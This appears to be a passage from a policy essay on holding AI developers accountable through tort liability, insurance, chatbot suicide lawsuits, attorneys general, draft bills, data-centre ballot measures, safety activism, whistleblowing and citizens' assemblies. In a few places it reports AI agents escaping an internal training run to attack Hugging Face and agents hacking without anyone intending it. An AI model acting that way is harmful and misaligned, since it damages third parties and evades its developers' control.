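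A claimant with standing still has to prove her case. In a negligence claim, she must generally show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused an injury that the law recognises (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

Suppose a woman sues a developer because she fears its next model will help someone build a biological weapon. A court will almost certainly dismiss her claim, however careless the developer has been, because she has suffered no loss and cannot show that an attack is about to happen.

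Even after an accident, causation may be hard to prove. A developer can blame the user, the business that built a product on its model, or someone who modified the model after release. Many scholars think AI is too opaque and unpredictable for the existing rules. Herbosch (2025) calls this assumption "technological exceptionalism" in *Liability for AI Agents*. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, with qualifications, for the most capable models, partly because it is flexible. Chatbots also make part of the proof easier because they leave a written record of what they told the victim.

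Courts can sometimes act earlier if the danger is imminent and threatens a particular person. In April 2026 a woman told a California court that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would again. About a week after she sued, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Legislators can also create duties that people can enforce before anyone is hurt, like the environmental duty behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

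### The Dutch SyRI judgment

Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect a general interest, which makes it easier to challenge a whole system. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government records on matters such as work, debts and benefits to pick out people who seemed likely to commit fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods and kept its risk model secret. Several privacy and human rights groups sued, and a large trade union joined them.

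On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither the judges nor the people SyRI flagged could check how it worked. The organisations that sued did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused, so they avoided the problem that defeated most claimants in *TransUnion*.

The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal, but its wider conduct changed less. The tax authority had been using a different risk model while it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the cabinet in January 2021. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

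### Why a company may ignore the worst harm

The possibility of a lawsuit can also change what companies do before anyone gets hurt. The economist Steven Shavell showed that if a company must pay for all the harm it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Officials don't need to know which precautions those are, which is useful when developers understand their models far better than anyone else. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) applies this argument to testing models before release.

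Shavell also noted that liability works badly, and safety regulation may do better, when a company could not pay for the full harm or has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay what a court might order.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $300 million testing programme would halve that chance.

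| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss without the tests | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss that the tests prevent | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the tests | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net result of testing | Gain of $200 million | Loss of $250 million |

The tests are worth their cost to society, but a developer that cares only about money will skip them because it would pay for at most a tenth of the harm. If the victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the developer could expect to pay for at most a twentieth. If the disaster killed everyone, it would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

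### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, compares AI to a tiger, whose owner must pay for a bite however well he trained and guarded the animal. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, which helps them when the evidence of it is inside the company.

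Strict liability does not increase the amount a developer can pay, and it can even give the developer less incentive to take care than negligence does. Suppose the tests cost $80 million instead of $300 million. Under strict liability, they still save the developer only $50 million, so it skips them. Under negligence, if courts regard the tests as reasonable care, a developer that runs them owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The tests then save it the whole $100 million, so it runs them. But this works only if courts know which tests of frontier AI are reasonable.

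Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for the danger in advance, through a premium that rises with the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that it must be compulsory because a company has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay. It cites research by the economist Judson Boomhower on Texas, which began requiring oil and gas producers to put up financial security against environmental damage. About 6% of the producers left the market at once. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems fell sharply.

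*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the liability system for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and even lobby for stricter regulation, because they would pay for accidents.

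The size of the damages is a serious difficulty. In the example above, halving the risk saves $300 million only if the developer and its insurer together face $600 billion in damages. The developer has $100 billion, so the insurer would have to cover the other $500 billion. That is about 30 times the $16 billion that American reactor owners' insurance and their shared fund can pay after an accident. Without past AI catastrophes to go by, insurers would also struggle to set a premium. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how uncertainty about liability had caused a panic in the American insurance market by the 1980s, when vaccine makers, day-care providers and others could not afford or obtain cover.

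### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm its developer can pay for, but the same fault could have caused a catastrophe. Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. Weil would use them to make developers pay for the risk of a large accident after a small one.

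In the example, society's expected loss is $1 billion and the developer's is $100 million, so the developer ignores $900 million. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model's fault first causes a $10 million accident. If a court would then add $9 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected cost rises by the $900 million it had ignored. If the tests also halve the chance of the small accident, they now cut the developer's expected cost by $500 million and are worth running.

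*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that no court has used punitive damages in this way, and that doing so may violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards should be ten or more times the compensation, whereas $9 billion in punitive damages would be 900 times the $10 million in compensation. The paper also argues that such an indirect and noisy signal is unlikely to make developers more careful. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 would award $900 million instead of $9 billion, and no evidence from a small accident could settle which estimate was right. Weil's rule might also discourage disclosures of near misses, such as Anthropic's in 2026, if each one could lead to billions of dollars in damages.

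The same paper says it would be better for the government to insure the largest risks and charge each developer according to the danger it creates. This would mean fewer lawsuits, but officials would have to estimate the same risk that juries find hard to judge. The paper acknowledges that governments could not pay damages for human extinction either. A premium charged in advance could still deter a developer, but so could a regulator with the power to stop a release.

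### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known AI injury cases concern individual deaths, which fit tort law much better than a future catastrophe does. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company had failed to protect him as he grew dependent on its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

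In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms. By then Character.AI, which was popular with teenagers, had stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational "headwinds" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants competing with its other creditors, so even a company once worth more than a billion dollars may be unable to pay for ordinary harms. Garcia had also sued Google, which had far more money.

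The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI published plans to improve its safeguards the same day and later introduced parental controls. It also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but relaxed other mental health restrictions a month later, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

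OpenAI's defence shows why causation matters. The company denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and argues that Raine broke its terms of service and had thought about suicide for years before using the product. The family's lawyer replies that Raine used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

In January 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 12 similar cases because they shared evidence and legal questions, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI was legally responsible. The lawsuits seem to have changed how both companies treat teenagers before any jury had ruled on either boy's death. But parents, journalists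 and legislators were also pressing the companies, partly because of what the lawsuits had alleged.

### Attorneys general

A state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, can sue for the public without finding an injured person. This power mattered when OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to restructure to raise more money. Most citizens cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, but the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could have asked a court to intervene.

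In May 2025, after talks with both officials, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In October the officials agreed not to oppose a revised plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would appoint the new company's board, and the nonprofit's safety committee could halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors would have to put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits.

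The attorneys general got these terms without a trial. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, challenged its move towards profit in court and lost in May 2026, when a jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

The agreement changed who controls OpenAI, but its effect on safety is less clear. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal training run, so the power to halt a release would not by itself have stopped them.

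On 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same wording. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main accusation is that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The complaints also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. If Iowa succeeds, a court will have penalised a developer for how it handles a model before release. Most attorneys general are elected, and these eight sued less than three weeks before the November elections, so public attention to AI may have encouraged them. But they need far less public attention to sue than Congress needs to pass a law.

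### The CLAIM Act

Existing law is uncertain when an AI agent does something that nobody intended. Many criminal laws require a particular state of mind. If an employee breaks into a competitor's computers, prosecutors can try to prove what he meant to do, but an AI agent may do the same damage without anyone at the developer knowing.

On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill to close this gap, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Victims could sue a developer under federal law if its AI system harmed them through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, and state laws would stay in force (National Law Review). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, which would help victims who had never used the developer's product.

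Developers' contracts with their customers also don't bind third parties. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hospital attacked by another company's agent never agreed to such terms.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a rival bill in the same month, which covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Murphy says executives could go to prison. That would deter them even if the company could never pay for the damage, so it partly avoids Shavell's problem. The CLAIM Act would make cases easier to win but would not make developers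 any more able to pay. Both bills would need to survive the filibuster and a possible veto.

### Settlements that hide evidence

The Meltons settled with General Motors in September 2013 and agreed to keep the terms confidential. The recall did not begin until five months later. A family may reasonably accept such a deal, since it brings money sooner and spares them a public trial. The company may pay extra for silence because evidence from one case can help the next claimant.

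*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so judges seldom establish what happened or set a precedent. Companies often settle late. In the Los Angeles litigation over social media and children's mental health, YouTube reached a confidential settlement a month before a trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

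Secrecy weakens other forms of accountability too. A legislator cannot cite documents she has never seen, and a regulator may not learn that a company knew about a danger. Some secrecy is reasonable. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's chat logs under seal, and few people would want strangers to read a dead teenager's private conversations. A company has a much weaker case for hiding its own safety tests.

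Grouping the ChatGPT cases should help, because lawyers can share evidence and the remaining families can continue if one settles. Attorneys general can also require a company to publish internal documents as a condition of settling. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required tobacco companies to open millions of pages of these documents to the public, and researchers still use them.

### Do courts change society?

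In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that courts can almost never produce major social reform alone, because they depend on others to carry out their rulings. In 1954, the Supreme Court declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. Ten years later, only 1.2% of Black children in the southern states attended school with white children. Congress then let federal officials withhold money from segregated schools, and by the 1972–73 school year the figure had risen to 91%.

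Charles Epp, another political scientist, compared the United States, Canada, Britain and India in *The Rights Revolution* (1998). He found that courts expanded individual rights most where organisations and specialist lawyers had steady funding to keep bringing cases. India had a written bill of rights and sympathetic judges but few organisations that could sustain such litigation, and its courts did less for ordinary people's rights than those advantages would suggest.

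Epp mainly explained what courts decided, while Rosenberg asked whether decisions changed people's lives, so both can be right. Epp's later book, *Making Rights Real* (2009), comes closer to answering Rosenberg's question. It found that fear of lawsuits helped change American policing, sexual harassment policies and playground safety, especially where professionals inside the institutions wanted reform and could use that fear to get it.

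The chatbot cases give both Epp and Rosenberg some support. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, filed four lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026 after a dozen earlier ones, the kind of sustained effort Epp thought necessary. But Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s in the same month that California's governor signed a chatbot safety law. The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that the lawsuits had increased scrutiny from state lawmakers. Rosenberg could reasonably argue that the lawsuits worked because legislators took up the issue.

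Legislators can also block lawsuits. After American cities sued gun makers over shootings, Congress gave the industry broad immunity in 2005. AI developers could seek similar protection, and if few voters were watching, they might get it in a clause of a much longer bill.

Sustained litigation also needs a steady supply of injured people. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so there will probably continue to be claimants. Organisations can then bring case after case, and companies can learn from each one. Those organisations have no client to represent if a danger has not injured anyone.

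## What can campaigners, employees and journalists add?

Safety campaigners without an injured client can still put pressure on a company. They can read documents that most voters ignore, complain to regulators, fill public hearings, and make a project more expensive by harming the company's reputation, putting off recruits or holding up permits. A few people can do this even when most of the public takes no part, as William Shurcliff did against the supersonic airliner. The largest mobilisation against the AI industry so far has been over data centres, the warehouses of computers where developers train and run their models.

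### Why neighbours organise

Suppose a data centre would cost the family across the road $10,000 in lost quiet and house value, and that starting a petition would raise the chance of stopping it by one percentage point. The petition is worth $100 to them, so it justifies $50 of their time. The citizen in the earlier example, one of a hundred million people at risk from an AI system, could expect only $0.0002 from the same effort. In the formula for when people act, *p* and *b* are both higher for the family. Their *s* is also higher because neighbours notice who comes to the meeting, and their *c* is lower because the council chamber is a short drive away.

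Patricia Spillman's family has farmed near Grove City, Ohio, since 1861. In May 2026 a developer submitted a plan for a data centre campus on 310 acres across the street. She refused an offer for her own land and formed Protect Grove City with two other women. They made sure everyone within three miles knew about the plan, and in June the council paused data centre development for a year. WVXU's *From Trenton to Grove City, data centers are on Ohio ballots* (2026) reports that the group then worked with a lawyer on an amendment to the city charter requiring a citywide vote on any very large development. The amendment passed with 54.6% of the vote, although Protect Grove City had raised just over $3,500 from 34 donors and its opponents had raised $145,000 from eight, mostly construction groups and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce.

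Data centres affect electricity bills differently from noise and water, because homes across a region share a power grid. A data centre in the next county can raise the same bills, so a household that blocks one nearby may save very little. Worry about bills probably does more to explain why so many people voted against data centres than why a few spent their evenings organising.

Secrecy also makes people angry. Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for over a year before residents learned of it, according to Lawfare. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) classified 243 Reddit posts opposing data centres and found that 43% were mainly about water and electricity and 34% about secrecy and local resistance. Reddit users are not typical citizens, but a survey of American adults in August 2026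 also found that most objections were practical. Talking Points Memo reports that 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers.

Once one town has won, others can copy its methods. A statewide group called Conserve Ohio helped more than a dozen communities draft ballot measures, and a coalition in Arizona travelled the country explaining how it had organised. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in the first three months of the year, to cover 49 states.

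Conserve Ohio has found it harder to organise the whole state. Its volunteers began collecting signatures in April for a constitutional amendment to ban large data centres. By mid-November they had about 150,000 of the roughly 459,000 they will need, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). Most Ohioans do not live near a proposed site, so they have less reason to help collect signatures.

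### What voters decided in November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for some industrial projects. Other totals in the press mostly cover different periods. For example, *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites the election website Ballotpedia's count of 46 out of 47 for the year up to 4 November.

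Ohio had 21 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres, and WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) shows that only 11 of them were bans. Some headlines gave the impression that every town had banned data centres.

| Kind of measure in Ohio | Number | Vote against the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on data centres above a set power demand, usually 25 megawatts | 8 | 61–80% |
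| Ban on all data centres | 3 | 76–82% |
| Reversal of a rezoning near a proposed site | 4 | At least 79% |
| Extra zoning review for large developments | 2 | 53% and 60% |
| Citywide vote on each large development | 1 | 54.6% |
| Noise rules, and a bond from developers who seek tax incentives | 1 | 87% |
| Agreement with a developer, which voters rejected | 1 | 82% |
| Advisory question on allowing data centres, which voters answered no | 1 | 87% |

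The closest results were on measures that could also affect other kinds of building. In Grove City, opponents warned that the amendment might delay a new high school. The amendment's drafters had chosen broad wording because other communities had been sued, or accused of discriminating against an industry, after restricting data centres by name. In Ohio, a developer was suing the city of Urbana over its ban.

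Voters in two Ohio cities also recalled officials who had supported data centres, a quicker and more personal penalty than most. They removed three commissioners in Piqua and the mayor in Urbana, with at least 70% voting for removal in each case.

Outside Ohio, a Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Maine's measure was a 180-day pause. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures. The result of 40 out of 41 is therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, because people seldom start a petition in a town where they expect to lose. Still, surveys find that most Americans would oppose a data centre in their own community.

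The measures have little effect on projects that are already approved. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), written for developers, explains that state law often protects these projects. It adds that existing data centres may be able to charge higher rents because they face fewer new competitors. Their owners could therefore quietly support campaigns against new ones.

### Project Blue

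In June 2025 Beale Infrastructure agreed to buy 290 acres of county land outside Tucson, Arizona, for a data centre campus called Project Blue. The company wanted Tucson to annex the site so that the campus could use city water. Opponents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and brought hundreds of people into the campaign. On 6 August the city council voted unanimously to end negotiations. AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) reports cheering in the chamber, but adds that Beale could still build outside the city.

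Beale agreed with Pima County to cool the computers with air instead of reclaimed water, and completed the purchase on Christmas Eve. The state then permitted two wells on the site, which may draw up to 96.5 acre-feet of groundwater a year, although Beale expects to use 17 to 22, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. The city would eventually have supplied treated wastewater, so its refusal led the company to pump groundwater in a desert. Air cooling needs much less water but often more electricity.

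The coalition went to court, claiming that the county had tried to hide why it was rezoning the land. KGUN's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reports that a judge rejected the claim around the time contractors began clearing the site in spring 2026. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that Beale expects to complete the first phase by the end of 2028 and that the argument has spread to three other places nearby. In one of them, Marana, the council had already voted unanimously to rezone about 600 acres for another of Beale's data centres, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*. The coalition changed how Project Blue will be cooled but did not stop its construction.

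### Does stopping a building restrain AI?

Estimates of how many data center projects local opposition has blocked or delayed vary widely. Data Center Watch counted 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure as 45, worth $68 billion. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed just three developments.

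The difference may be partly because developers often withdraw before a council votes, and many councils ban data centres nobody has yet proposed. The higher figures also combine projects that opponents stopped with projects that were only delayed. In the second quarter of 2025, Data Center Watch counted eight blocked projects and nine delayed ones. The AI security company that runs Data Center Watch also sells risk analysis to AI companies, though Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) quotes the Data Center Watch author as saying that no client pays for the counts.

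Nearly six gigawatts of data center capacity opened worldwide in 2025, a record that 2026 was on course to beat, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The elections may slow construction. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom* reports that OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for next year's capacity, and that one investor thought 25% to 35% of US construction planned for next year was at risk.

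Developers will rebuild some of the blocked projects elsewhere. If opponents block ten projects of equal size and seven are rebuilt a year later, the opponents have prevented three and delayed seven. Counts of blocked projects do not include how many get rebuilt, so they are not enough to judge the opponents' effect on AI. The vote cannot have caused Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, announced the next day, because a company needs more than a day to plan an expansion that large. The Cato Institute treats the expansion as a sign of what American towns could lose.

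Training new models may be both the computing most likely to move abroad and the kind that matters most for catastrophic risk. In Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*, the consultant Stanislav Kazanov predicts that data centres for training are more likely to go abroad, while systems answering Americans' requests will stay close to their users. Stricter local rules could therefore push developers to train dangerous models in countries with less oversight. Developers can also split their computing among smaller sites. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for projects of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under Ohio's usual limit.

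The industry's concessions have also been about buildings. After the election, a coalition of data centre companies published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, which WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) describes as covering matters such as paying for power, saving water and hiring locally. None of them concerns what developers do with the computers. A state could ask for more, for instance by permitting only data centres whose tenants accept outside safety audits. Voters might accept such a bargain, since the AI Policy Institute found less support for banning a local data centre when the alternative came with compulsory safeguards.

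### Campaigns about AI safety itself

PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to halt the development of the most capable models until someone can make them safe. It has groups in 17 countries and relies on volunteers and lawful protest. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that about 100 people a week volunteered after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and 681 in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Attendance at PauseAI's marches has grown less than volunteering has. The November march in London drew "hundreds", as the February one had, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

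PauseAI has had some influence on legislators. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter it had organised, accusing Google of breaking a safety promise by releasing a model before publishing details of its tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The signatories had asked the company a specific question, but they had no power to make it answer.

Pull the Plug, a British group with about 300 members, prefers to disrupt events. In autumn 2026 four members interrupted a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking and posted the video. One of them, a bartender named Emma, said she wanted to show people "that they don't have to feel powerless". Disruption makes sense as an answer to resignation like Marcus's, but it could put off people who agree with the cause, and there is no sign yet that it has changed a company's plans.

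The Future of Life Institute has far more money than either group, including cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars that the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021. It has often used well-known names. In 2023 it published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, but none of the leading ones did. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, with support from hundreds of prominent people, from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes the institute's $8 million advertising campaign, which focuses on children, creativity and work instead of extinction. This choice of themes matches the research on which messages persuade people.

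The institute's campaign cost more than 2,000 times what Protect Grove City had raised, yet Protect Grove City won a binding rule. The main reason is probably that Ohio law let residents put a charter amendment to a vote. People who want a pause in AI development have no such procedure at the national level and have to persuade legislators or the companies.

Campaigners have had more success finding allies. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and so do teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and a conservative family institute. Such allies could give the cause members who are already organised, as churches did for the Anti-Saloon League. But an organisation can endorse a declaration without asking its members to do anything.

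Many safety groups still depend on a few donors. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have received much less money than other parts of the AI safety movement. Gates used to run such a group and so is not neutral, but Olson's theory predicts the same shortage.

### When an AI company pays for safety advocacy

Anthropic has filled part of that gap by donating to Public First's nonprofit arm. When it gave $20 million in February 2026, it argued that there were few organised efforts to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to opponents of regulation. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused the company of using fear to capture its regulators.

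The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both sides. It counts money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's leaders and investors as part of more than $180 million from a small group with a stake in how governments regulate AI. On this view, it hardly matters that one donor wants stricter rules, since the public chose neither side.

A donor can influence a group without giving it orders. The group's staff know which campaigns might cost them next year's budget, so they may push for audits, which Anthropic supports, and say little about a pause, which would stop the company's business. Outsiders can check whether the group ever opposes its donor on something that would cost the donor a lot of money. A group that took Anthropic's money and publicly attacked the company's draft bill in October would have passed that test.

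Secret donors are worse because nobody can check their motives. Pull the Plug's organisers say their backer works in the AI industry but will not name the person. The donor may be a frightened engineer who would lose their job if colleagues found out, or an investor in a rival company, and the public cannot tell which.

### What employees can disclose

Residents of a town who can hear a generator have no similar way to notice a failed safety test. A developer's staff know which results the company left out of its reports, which tests it shortened to meet a deadline, and how its models behave before release. Regulators often don't know what to ask for until an employee tells them.

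In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat, and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Piper then published company documents containing the terms, some signed by senior executives. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements and that their shares were safe.

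No regulator had ordered this. OpenAI was competing for a small number of researchers, and few of them would want to join a company that could silence them for life. The evidence was also in documents, so OpenAI could dispute little of it.

A month later, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

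California's SB 53 has since closed part of this gap. The law bars large developers from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and requires them to provide an anonymous way to report inside the company. But it protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who notices a problem by chance may not be covered. It also applies only to reports made to officials or to certain people inside the company, so it doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

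European law is more generous. Since August 2026 its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they can protect someone who goes public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent. A US bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers from AI, even if no law has been broken. It would also stop companies from making them sign those rights away. These laws do more for people who stay and report, and none of them would help someone who resigns voluntarily and gives up future shares.

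### Should worried employees leave?

David Robinson was the lead writer of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was well placed to know what they left out. When he resigned in the autumn of 2026, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. An outsider cannot easily decide between such general statements. The dispute over exit agreements was easier to settle because Piper had the documents. A resigning employee who can lawfully give a regulator similar documents will usually achieve more than one who offers only an opinion of the company.

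Yoshua Bengio's October appeal to such employees was titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A strong reason to leave is that a respected safety team makes a company look more responsible than it may be, and helps it to recruit, sell and reassure legislators. People who leave can also speak more freely and work for a regulator or an independent evaluator, both of which need experts.

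The main danger, which the economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, and then nobody inside complains. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic, where he can still see unreleased models and argue about them. Hirschman also thought that complaints carry more weight when managers believe the person complaining might leave, so employees who would never resign have less influence.

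The effect of resigning also depends on how many people leave. If one of a developer's 100 safety researchers leaves, the company loses about 1% of its safety work until it replaces her. If 60 leave together, it may have to delay its next model, or it may release it with fewer tests. Leaving makes more sense than staying only if they expect a delay. A law that required outside approval before release would make mass resignation much safer, because the company could not simply carry on without them.

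Nuclear power offers one precedent. In February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division and told Congress that reactors were unsafe. That June, Californians rejected a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power by about two to one, but the state had just passed milder laws, one of which blocked new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. The resignations gave the campaign expert witnesses. It is impossible to tell how far they influenced legislators, who were also trying to head off the ballot measure.

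### What reporters can and cannot enforce

Piper could protect sources who were afraid to speak openly, compare their accounts and publish before OpenAI had prepared an answer. She could succeed with hardly any public attention because the readers who mattered most were AI researchers and OpenAI's own staff.

Journalists have less power over a company that can withstand being unpopular. In Vineland, New Jersey, hundreds of residents had attended meetings to oppose a data centre whose computing power Microsoft will use under a deal worth up to $19 billion. In August 2026 Floodlight News and The Guardian found that the site was running dozens of gas generators without state permits. New Jersey's environmental regulator then issued a $1.1 million fine, according to The New Republic, and told the site to apply for permits or stop running the generators by 6 November.

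The fine was less than 0.01% of the deal's value. The developers contested the fine, arguing that they needed no permits, and reportedly kept the generators running. In the days after the election, residents said the site was louder than ever.

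## Can a small group of citizens stand in for an inattentive public?

Protesters, petitioners and whistleblowers volunteer, so a minister or a company can dismiss them as an unusual minority. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot instead. The members study an issue, question experts and recommend a policy. Supporters think an assembly can show what the public would want if everyone had time to study the issue.

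### Why members pay attention

The citizen in the earlier example had a one-in-a-million chance of changing AI policy, so she had little reason to learn about it. Suppose she joins an assembly of 101 people that decides by majority vote. If each of the other 100 is equally likely to vote either way, there is about an 8% chance that they split evenly and her vote decides the result. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes, her chance of casting the deciding vote is still about 1%. She can also persuade other members during the discussions.

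But governments often ignore assemblies. If hers follows one recommendation in ten, her 8% chance falls to 0.8%. With $200 at stake, that chance is worth $1.60 to her, too little to justify several days of meetings. If she values a stranger's dollar at a hundredth of her own, and a hundred million strangers have as much at stake as she does, the same chance is worth about $1.6 million to her. Being in a small group is therefore a strong reason to pay attention mainly for people who care at least slightly about others.

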